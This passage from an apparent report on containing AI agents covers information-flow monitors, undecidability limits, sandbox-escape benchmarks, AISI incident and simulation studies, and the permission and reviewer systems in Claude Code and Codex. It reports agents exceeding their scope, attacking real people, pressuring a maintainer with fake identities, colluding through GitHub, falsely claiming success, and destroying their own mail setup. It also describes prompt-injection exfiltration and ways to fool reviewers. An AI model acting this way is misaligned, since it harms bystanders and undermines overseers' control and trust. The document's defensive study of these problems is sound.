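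If the model runs on its provider's servers, the harness at every step sends the provider everything the agent has read. A strict version of the monitor would therefore end the run as soon as the agent had read the settings file. The developer must either trust the provider with the password or keep it out of the model's prompt.

The monitor needs more than two states when the agent can write files. At command 59, the shop's agent writes a note for later sessions. If the note contains the password and the monitor resets before the next session, the agent can then read the note and send it, because nobody marked it as secret. To prevent this, the monitor must mark every file the agent writes after reading a secret, mark any file the agent later makes from those, and keep the marks between sessions. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) argues that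 without such labels on an agent's stored memory, leaks between sessions become the default. Lampson avoided this problem by requiring that a confined program have no memory.

### Why one run cannot show what leaked

No monitor that watches a single run can exactly follow the better rule of refusing only the messages that reveal a secret. Whether a message reveals a secret depends on what the agent would have sent if the secret had been different, and a single run doesn't show that.

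*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) makes this distinction precise. A trace property is a set of acceptable runs, and a system satisfies it if all its runs are in the set. "No network write after a file read" is a trace property. A run violates it if the system reads a file and later writes to the network, which anyone with a record of the run can check.

A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, each represented by the set of all its possible runs. One example is noninterference, which requires that secret inputs make no difference to what outsiders see. To check a run for noninterference, one has to know whether the system could also produce a run without the secret inputs that looks the same from outside, and a record of the original run does not show this.

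Clarkson and Schneider illustrate the problem with a secret bit. A cautious program may output 0, 1 or the secret bit, while a leaky program always outputs the secret bit. The policy is that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. The cautious program satisfies it because both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, but the leaky program violates it. Yet any run of the leaky program could also be a run of the cautious one. For example, if the secret and the output are both 1, the record of that run fits both programs.

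The shop's agent could similarly leak information without copying any data. Suppose it searches the web for "address without postcode Hong Kong". The query contains no customer's name or address. But if the agent would have used a different query for a customer in Leeds, the query reveals to the search engine's operator roughly where one of the shop's customers lives.

Schneider had already noted that monitors meant to prevent information flow enforce a stricter policy, which rules out the leaks along with some harmless runs. The two-state monitor therefore blocks some useful work because it judges one run at a time, and better programming alone cannot prevent that.

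### Labels that spread

A harness can still reduce the waste by labeling individual pieces of data instead of treating the whole run as secret. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a system that labels messages, stored variables and tool results, or separate fields of a result if necessary, and checks the labels before each tool call. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a rule that allows data to be sent only if every recipient may read it. Under that rule, the shop's password could go to the mail server but not to a forum.

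In an ordinary program, an engineer can often trace which inputs affected an output, but nobody can do this precisely for a language model that has read both the password and the error message. The system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* therefore applies their labels to the model's whole reply. Anything the agent then produces from that reply may need the same labels.

Security researchers call this label creep, and it can happen quickly. Suppose an agent makes 20 tool calls, and everything after its first secret read counts as secret. If one call, at a random position, reads a secret, that read and the calls after it make up an average of 10.5 of the 20 calls. With two such reads, the average from the first read onward is 14, and with ten it is about 19.

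Splitting the work among several agents can help, because an agent that has not seen a secret does not carry its label. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated teams of agents with different arrangements for passing information to one another. They measured the loss as the share of tool calls that either introduced a secret label or took place under one. The loss was lower when agents could send information directly to whoever needed it, because labels did not spread to the agents in between. It was also lower when the same few agents handled all the secret material.

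Adding agents also reduced the loss, but it gave the developer more connections to watch. Five agents that can all contact one another have 10 connections, while 20 agents have 190. No arrangement eliminated the loss. The simulation used no language model and counted calls that a strict policy might block, not tasks that failed, so it does not show how much work a real team of agents would lose.

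Gregory and colleagues conclude that developers also need declassification, a controlled way to remove labels. In the shop, a person could read the proposed web search, confirm that it reveals nothing important and approve it. The agent could then continue, but this would bring back a check on single steps, with its misses and false alarms.

### What an arbitrary script will do

Checkers and monitors both need to know what a command does. That is easy for a command that lists files. It is much harder for a command that runs a thousand-line script which the agent wrote a minute earlier. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, use a classic result about computers to prove that no procedure can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will do harm. Adapted to the shop, the proof goes like this:

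1. Suppose someone has a procedure that takes any program and its input, always finishes, and correctly reports whether the program will do harm.
2. Take any program T that does no harm itself. Write a script that runs T and then, once T has finished, deletes the shop's orders.
3. The script does harm if T eventually finishes, and does none if T runs forever.
4. The procedure could therefore tell us, for any T, whether T finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program, so the supposed procedure cannot exist.

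Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every non-trivial property of what programs do. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which anyone can check by counting. Similarly, a checker can always tell whether a script contains the word "delete", but it can't always tell whether running the script will delete anything.

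The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research center at Cambridge, replied in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers care about particular ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, they can prove many useful things about a specific program, particularly if its author wrote it with such proofs in mind.

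A checker can also refuse every script it cannot prove safe. If its proofs are sound, it never passes a harmful script, but it rejects some harmless ones. A time limit also helps in principle. If the harness stops every script after ten minutes, the checker could first run the script for ten minutes in a copy of the system and see what happens. The copy would have to match the real computer in everything that affects what the script does, including the replies from any websites it contacts.

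Designers can avoid the problem more directly by restricting the agent's command language. Suppose an agent that answers the shop's customers can only look up an order, draft a reply or mark an order for a refund. People can examine everything these three commands do, and Rice's theorem does not prevent this, because the agent cannot use the commands to write an arbitrary program or start another one. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that nobody can check every possible AI model, but that people can build systems from a finite set of operations they have already proved acceptable.

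A restricted language can be richer than three commands. Odersky and colleagues have agents write their actions as short programs in a limited form of the programming language Scala. To read a file or use the network, a program needs a capability, a value that grants that particular access. The compiler, which checks the code and translates it for the computer, tracks which capabilities each part of the program can use. Secret data arrives in a wrapper, and only code that holds no capabilities may work on it. An agent can therefore compute something from a secret document, but if its program tries to write the contents to an ordinary file, the compiler rejects the program before it runs.

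This method also avoids the limit on monitors that watch one run, because the compiler examines the program's text and draws conclusions about every possible run. Schneider excluded compilers from his analysis for that reason. Odersky and colleagues report that agents could work in the restricted language with no significant loss in task performance. The protection still depends on the compiler and the library behind it, and on people having marked the right data as secret. *LACUNA* (2026) uses the same general approach. Agent-generated code that has no network capability cannot send what it has read, whatever instructions a prompt injection contains.

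Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that restrictions of this kind can help with a superintelligence, since they expect people to want one that can run any program and take the state of the world as input. CSER answers that designers could build even a very capable AI that does not run arbitrary programs, and it is right that the theorem does not rule this out. Gwern's question about oracles, whether people would accept a restricted system, applies here too, and Alfonseca and colleagues have a point that the most useful systems will be the hardest to restrict.

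Coding agents already show this difficulty, because they have to run programs they have just edited. If an agent's command language includes "run the program", it permits whatever the program can do. A developer who cannot restrict the program can still restrict its environment, for example by running it in a sandbox with no network connection. Nobody then has to work out beforehand whether the program would try to send e-mails.

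## Experiments on whether agents leave their sandboxes or exceed their instructions

A sandbox with no network connection protects the shop's customers only if the agent can't get out of it. If the developer opens the network so that the agent can install a package, protecting the customers also depends on the agent using the connection only for that. Researchers test these two conditions separately. They measure ability by telling an agent to break out of a sandbox and counting how often it succeeds, and tendency by giving it some other task and checking whether it crosses a limit along the way. An agent may be able to escape but never try, and an agent that ignores its instructions may do damage without escaping, using the access it already has.

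### Agents told to break out

In March 2026, researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, released SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 tasks in which an agent must break out of a container. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes the tasks, each of which has a known weakness built in. Four of the weaknesses are in the software that manages groups of containers, eight in the software or settings used to run a single container, and six in the shared kernel.

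An agent that succeeds must not end up loose on the researchers' computers, so they put one sandbox inside another:

1. They start a virtual machine and save a file on it that contains a secret string of characters.
2. Inside the virtual machine they start a container with one weakness, and give the agent a shell in the container.
3. They tell the agent that it is in a container and that its task is to get out, but not which weakness to look for.
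4. If the agent submits the right string, it has left the container. It is still inside the virtual machine.

A run counts as an escape only if the agent gives the correct string. The agent's own claim of success would not be enough, because DeepSeek-R1 wrongly claimed success in 87% of the failed runs that the researchers checked. In most tasks the agent had administrator rights inside the container, and nobody monitored it or tried to stop it.

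A security expert rated each task from 1 to 5 by how long a professional would need. At levels 1 and 2, which should take under 30 minutes, the large models escaped in most runs. Many of these tasks involve configuration mistakes, such as giving the container more permissions than it needs. At level 3, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each escaped in 40% of runs, and neither escaped at level 4 or 5.

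Over all 18 tasks, GPT-5 escaped in 50% of runs, while the later GPT-5.2 managed only 27%. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. Their own records of the failed runs point to another possible cause:

| Model | Runs in which it escaped | Failed runs in which it stopped before using up its budget |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 0% |
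| GPT-5.2 | 27% | 92% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16% | 80% |

GPT-5.2 also refused 4 of the 18 tasks in its first reply, and often wrote mid-run that it would need authorization to go on. Its score therefore probably understates what it could do if it kept trying. Even a test of ability partly measures willingness, so a low score doesn't prove that a sandbox is strong enough.

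The score also depends on how long the model is allowed to work. The original limit was 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Each tenfold increase in tokens raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Many runs cost about a dollar, so an attacker could easily pay for more. Repeated attempts may help less than the average success rate suggests. An agent with an independent 40% chance of escaping on each try has a 92% chance of escaping at least once in five tries. But a 40% average could also mean that the agent always solves two tasks in five and never solves the other three, in which case more tries would not help.

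Soon after the release, Marchand and colleagues tested newer models with a limit of 100 million tokens, 40 times the original. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once in five tries. It failed in 14 runs, so its success rate was about 84% if all 90 runs finished. Opus 4.5 had escaped in about half its runs a few months earlier, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of a better model from that of a much larger token budget.

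All 14 of those failures were crashes. While trying to break out, the agent had damaged its sandbox so badly that it could no longer run commands. The other three new models crashed the sandbox in 47% to 65% of their failed runs. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and stop the agent. That is reasonable in a test of escape, but a crash can itself do harm. In some runs the whole virtual machine, not only the container, stopped responding. If the shop's developer ran the container directly on the shop's computer, the same kind of failure could crash the computer.

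Every weakness in the test was already documented, and careful settings and regular updates would remove them, so the results don't show how often agents could escape from a well-maintained sandbox. The researchers also did not test whether agents could get out of the virtual machine. However, models found four ways out that the researchers had not intended, including unchanged default login details. If specialists left such openings in a sandbox built to test escapes, ordinary developers will probably leave some too. Marchand and colleagues cite advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to use a hypervisor as the minimum, with a container inside it.

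Later models have done well in tests of related skills. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra escaped from a browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network with strong defenses and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra reached the target in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol reached it in none. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the agents a better starting position than AISI intended. The test measured skill at attacking a network, which is only part of what an agent would need to leave a good sandbox.

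A sandbox can also fail to keep information out, which was one of Chalmers's worries. In April 2026, AISI reported on OpenClaw, an open-source agent it had put in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite some countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

### Crossing limits on the way to another goal

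Whether an agent would try any of this without being told to is a separate matter. In December 2025, AISI reported that none of the models it had tested showed harmful or spontaneous behavior, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. By July 2026 it had found cheating in all its tests of hacking skill. AISI counts an action as cheating if it is out of scope or explicitly prohibited and the agent takes it to achieve the task's goal, as Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) explains. (The scope of a hacking test is the set of systems that the agent may attack.)

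The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports cheating rates for five models, from 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4 down to 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview, which solved every task in SandboxEscapeBench, cheated least, so a ranking of models by ability can be quite different from a ranking by tendency to cheat.

Later that month, some of AISI's agents targeted real people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models, in which agents had to break into a simulated network and find a protected piece of data. AISI had connected the agents' virtual machines to the internet so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous activity.

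In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organizations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the behavior began, and stopped the runs within about an hour.

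No agent tried to break out of its virtual machine, but some exceeded a limit that AISI had enforced only through instructions. According to OpenAI (2026), the prompt named the networks that agents could attack and several systems that they could not, but it didn't explain what they could use the internet for. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the task look impossible to solve within its scope. This mistake can't fully explain the behavior, because agents also exceeded the limit in some runs with correct instructions.

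Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open network and the missing classifiers. The network connection made the attacks possible, but it doesn't explain why some models took unsanctioned actions more often than others. Mythos 5 took them in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, while the other five models took none in 44.

The runs affected one another, so these figures are not failure rates for independent runs. One agent left public messages on GitHub that offered to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found the messages and used what it had left. AISI had separated the agents from its other systems, but separate runs could still communicate through GitHub.

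Narrower network access would have helped, though perhaps not enough. An allowlist, which limits a sandbox to approved destinations, could have blocked the anonymity network that set off AISI's alarm. But many developers would put GitHub on the list, because their agents fetch code from it. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, and it is adding monitoring that can block an action during a run.

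### The same temptation in a simulation

To find out how common such behavior is, AISI needed many more runs and could not risk more real targets. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, therefore used a language model to write 100 scenarios. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that the real target uses. They ran each scenario five times with GPT-6 Astra before its public release:

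1. The agent gets a difficult hacking task and a list of the networks that are in scope.
2. It usually also gets a summary of earlier attempts, all of which have failed. Harnesses write summaries like this when a run's history becomes too long for the model to read.
3. The internet appears to be available, as if someone had left it on by accident. Nothing in the prompt suggests attacking anyone there.
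4. Whenever the agent issues a command, another model writes a realistic result. No command actually runs.

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-5.5 never completed the attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. AISI had again switched off the classifiers, which would probably have blocked much of this in normal use. But some runs ran out of time mid-attack, so more attacks might have been completed in longer runs.

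Souly and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on the ten scenarios that had most often led it out of scope in early testing. It completed the attack in 26 of 50 runs with the standard instructions, and in 4 of 49 when they added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Developers should include such a sentence, but also plan for agents that sometimes disregard it, as GPT-6 Astra did.

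In the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs, while the two older models never asked. The harness answered every question with the same automatic message, telling the model to proceed using its best judgment. In 44% of runs the model treated this as approval, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was automatic. Asking was an improvement, but it offered no protection because the harness could not refuse permission.

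### Whether the agents took the targets for real

Agents can notice that they are in a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on eight models in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, and GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated. It may have attacked partly because it believed the targets were fake, in which case it would attack real ones less often.

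However, the model's written reasoning is weak evidence of why it acted. In one run it counted 63 characters in a string that had 64 and treated the supposed error as a sign of a fake. It also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real. Models have done similar things outside simulations, including in four incidents that Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* examines, so the artificial setting cannot explain all of this behavior.

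The results for the eight models also show how hard it is to separate tendency from ability:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
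| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero. GPT-5.5 mostly wrote that the attack would not work, so it might well try more often where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that the attack was out of scope or harmful, which sounds more reassuring.

But Anthropic's newer models also wrote much more often that they might be in a test of their behavior. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models behave better in general or are only better at recognizing this kind of test. A model may attack less than it would in ordinary use if it suspects a test of its behavior, and more if it thinks its targets are fake.

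Järviniemi and colleagues also revisited the July attack on the software project. They took the summary of the run from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they let the model continue, with simulated results. Separately, they gave it the same summary and asked whether the attack was in scope and whether it would hurt anyone.

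Once about four facts were added, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But when working on the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with 16 added facts. Adding a section that explicitly told it not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. Most of the other models tested also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people.

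Developers therefore cannot find out what an agent will do by asking it whether an action is harmful. Monitors that read a model's reasoning can also be misled. Mythos 5 often justified its attack by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. It cited, among other things, a file of instructions for an AI coding tool in the project, but human programmers keep such files too. A monitor that accepted the claim would have allowed the attack. Anthropic concluded that one of its own monitors would probably have missed a similar incident for this reason.

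All of these agents had hacking tasks, unlike most agents. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that in browsing and office work, GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, the reverse of AISI's ranking. OpenAI was judging its own product, but both findings could be correct, because a hacking agent is supposed to break into things and only has to choose the right target, while an agent doing office work has no reason to break into anything. In another AISI evaluation, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four models as coding assistants inside an AI lab and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. The shop's agent is more like these coding assistants than like AISI's hacking agents.

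### Agents that strangers can talk to

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to make agents fail. In AISI's tests, by contrast, nobody urged the agents to misbehave. The six agents in the study ran on OpenClaw, two with Claude Opus 4.6 and four with Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights anyone can download. Each had its own virtual machine, a shell, long-term memory, an e-mail account and access to the chat service Discord.

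The set-up was unusually permissive. The agents had unrestricted use of the shell and could edit the files containing their own operating instructions. People other than their owners could also message them directly, against OpenClaw's security advice. Shapira and colleagues wanted to find out what could go wrong and did not estimate how often it would. Their eleven cases are therefore weak evidence about how a carefully configured agent with a single user would behave.

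The agents were much less persistent than Mythos 5 was in July. They could schedule their own work but rarely did, and mostly waited for detailed instructions. They still caused trouble in ordinary use. One agent was told to check its e-mail and respond when appropriate, and it kept answering messages it had already answered because nobody had specified when it should stop. In several other cases, agents reported finishing a task when the state of the computer showed that they had not. The shop's developer, who reads only the agent's final message, would not have noticed the error.

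One of the researchers asked Ash, an agent that belonged to someone else, to keep a made-up password secret, and later asked it to delete the e-mail that contained the password. Ash had no tool for deleting e-mails, so after some searching it offered to reset the entire e-mail account on its machine. It asked for confirmation twice, both times from the researcher rather than its owner. It then reset the account without properly checking that the secret would be gone, and lost access to its mail. The virtual machine kept the damage away from everyone's personal computers, but the e-mail account was inside the virtual machine's boundary, where Ash was free to destroy it.

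## Measurements from products: sandboxes, permissions and approval prompts

Companies that sell agents have to draw a boundary like Ash's for all their customers at once. They decide which files, networks and passwords an agent can use freely, and when it has to ask for approval. Anthropic's May 2026 post explains how the company did this for three products, and its other posts report how well the safeguards work. Almost all the figures in these posts come from Anthropic's own data or from tests it paid for. OpenAI's figures on its coding agent, Codex, also come from the company itself.

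### Three products, three boundaries

Anthropic's chat site, claude.ai, can write and run code as well as answer questions. Claude Code is a coding agent that runs on a developer's computer. Claude Cowork is an agent for general office work on a desktop computer.

| | claude.ai | Claude Code, with its sandbox on | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where commands run | In a temporary container on Anthropic's servers | On the user's computer, within limits that the operating system enforces | In a virtual machine on the user's computer |
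| What they can read | Files in the current session | Almost everything on the computer, unless the user excludes it | Folders the user has chosen, and Claude's settings folder |
| What they can write | Files in the current session, which then disappear | The project folder | The chosen folders, unless the user makes them read-only or forbids deletion |
| What the agent can contact | Services the user has connected | Sites the user has approved | Sites on an allowlist, and services the user has connected |
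| Where the user's credentials are | On the user's computer, out of reach | On the same computer, often in files the agent can read | In the computer's password store, outside the virtual machine |
| What a failure could damage | The session's files, or Anthropic's servers and other customers' data if code escapes | The project folder, and any secret that reaches an approved site | The chosen folders, and whatever the connected services allow |

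The claude.ai container uses gVisor, software that handles most of the container's requests itself so that few reach the host's kernel. This is sensible, given how often agents escaped badly configured containers in SandboxEscapeBench. Since no code runs on the user's computer, Anthropic mainly had to protect its own servers and isolate its customers from one another. The shop's developer could upload the program and download a repaired version, but the agent couldn't repair it in place or keep its workspace for the next day.

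At first, Claude Code let the agent read files freely but required approval to change a file, run a shell command or use the network. Anthropic thought this would work because most users were developers who could judge a command. Within weeks, users were paying less attention to the approval prompts, so the company added the operating-system sandbox.

Anthropic's documentation page *Sandboxing* lists gaps in Claude Code's sandbox. The sandbox confines shell commands and any programs they start, but the agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules. If a command fails because of the sandbox, the agent can ask the user for permission to run it outside the sandbox. If the sandbox cannot start at all, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. Users can turn off these last two behaviors.

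Cowork's typical user is an office worker, who can't be expected to judge a shell command that deletes files. Anthropic therefore relied on a fixed boundary. At first the whole agent, including its harness, ran inside a virtual machine, and no program outside it could grant an exception. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working. Anthropic then moved the harness outside and kept only code execution inside.

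Anthropic says this change made little difference to security, because the virtual machine still controls which files and networks the code can reach. However, a program outside the virtual machine now acts on the model's output. Anthropic also moved some connectors, the programs that link the agent to other software, onto the user's computer, where they have the same access as other software the user installs.

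### What people do with approval prompts

Anthropic reported in May that users approved roughly 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, puts the rate at 97%. A high rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 99% of commands if one in a hundred were dangerous.

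An experiment in the August post gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it caused no harm. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

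The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than the owner of a real project, but they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The decline over a session could partly reflect differences between people, if testers who clicked quickly also saw more prompts. Even if the true figure for real projects is two or three times the measured 13.6%, it does not look like adequate protection.

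Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of single permission requests. A plan probably contains more to disagree with, but it also shows the purpose of the commands, which a developer can't see in a request to "run the program". Experienced users have partly moved to supervising whole tasks. They approve commands automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupt the agent more often while it works. This kind of supervision depends on users noticing when the agent goes off course.

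As of June 2026, about half the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing certain shell commands without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python. Allowing an interpreter is almost as broad as allowing any shell command, because the agent can write any program and run it. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI also allowed every command that began with "python".

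A sandbox can reduce the number of approval prompts without requiring users to answer them better. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that the company's operating-system sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. This figure doesn't measure harm, but the prompts that disappear are mostly for commands that the sandbox already confines, so the remaining ones are more likely to deserve attention.

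The sandbox only works if it restricts both files and the network. An agent with free use of the network can send out any secrets it can read, and one with no network connection but free use of the computer's files could change the system to get a connection.

### A second model as the reviewer

Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have used automatic review by default, unless the user chose another setting. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the procedure:

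1. Actions that only read files go ahead without review. So do edits inside the project folder, because the developer can inspect and reverse them with version control, software that keeps earlier versions of files.
2. For other actions, including most shell commands, a model gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking.
3. If it objects, it examines the action again, this time reasoning at length, and makes the final decision.
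4. If it blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and involve a person.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material it has read. The agent therefore can't argue for its actions, and a prompt injection on a web page doesn't reach the reviewer directly. But the reviewer also lacks some useful information. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent names a particular job, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up.

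Anthropic's figure of 83% comes from this system. The company collected 52 real cases in which Claude tried to go beyond what the user authorized, and the reviewer missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4%, or about one in 250.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A better model might interpret such requests more accurately, but some are ambiguous to people too.

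The reviewer also blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with the paid testers. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed only six that testers had blocked. Those commands were clearly dangerous, so they were probably easier to judge than the 52 real cases. Anthropic's engineers concede that switching to automatic review is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every command, though the experiment suggests that few people check that carefully for long.

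Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The harm ratings also came from a model.

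Automatic review did much worse in an outside test, missing 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authorization, according to a secondhand summary, besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* The result suggests that 83% is too optimistic when instructions are vague, but it doesn't estimate the miss rate in ordinary work, because the testers deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together.

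Neither the model's training nor a reviewer that looks for the user's consent helps much when the user has been deceived. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tested this by persuading a colleague to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with an instruction to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials in 24 of those runs. This result applies to one prompt and doesn't measure how often Claude leaks credentials in general.

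The request came from the user, so the model had little reason to find it suspicious. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing network traffic would work in this situation. Its automatic reviewer now has a rule against approving the release of secrets, but the reviewer is a model and can still miss things. The sandbox's default settings would not have kept the agent from reading the credentials either, because they let it read most of the computer's files. The developer has to block access to the folder that holds the credentials.

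### How OpenAI sets up Codex

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* similarly separates the sandbox mode, which determines what a command can reach, from the approval policy, which determines when the agent must ask. On a developer's computer, Codex can normally read files and change those in the project folder, but has no network access. It asks before exceeding these limits. If the folder has no version control, OpenAI recommends a read-only mode.

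Codex's sandbox is on by default, while Claude Code users have to turn theirs on. Codex is also stricter when the sandbox cannot enforce the chosen limits. It refuses to run the command, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*. Users can still remove both the sandbox and the approval prompts by choosing full access, a setting OpenAI labels dangerous.

The cloud version installs packages before the agent starts work. A setup phase can use the network and any secrets the developer has supplied to download what the project needs. The system then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline unless the developer has enabled internet access. An offline agent can't download another package if it later finds that it needs one.

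Codex also has an optional automatic reviewer, but it judges only requests to cross the sandbox's boundary. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate its workload with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewer, which approved them | 713 |
| Went to the reviewer, which refused, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
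| Went to the reviewer, which refused, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With manual approval, someone would have had to answer all 720 requests, or about 14 in a run of 200 actions. The reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent exceeded its authority. This result doesn't show that it is better than Anthropic's reviewer, because the two companies used different cases.

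OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer that usually sees the user's messages, the agent's visible messages and the results of the agent's commands. The reviewer can therefore check where a name or a file came from, but text from the agent or a web page can also influence it. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. The reviewer never sees actions that stay inside the sandbox, such as deleting half the project folder.

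Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare its agents with OpenAI's by running 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times against each model. No attack succeeded against three Claude models with automatic review, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's reviewer. Most of the gap came from the models. With full access and no reviewer, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's safeguards appear to have stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before the results appeared.

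### An allowed address can do many things

Cowork's allowlist had to include the address of Anthropic's API, because the product can't work without it. An outside party reported that instructions hidden in a file could make Claude upload a user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The virtual machine worked as intended, but the filter on its traffic failed to block the upload because it checked only whether the destination was on the allowlist.

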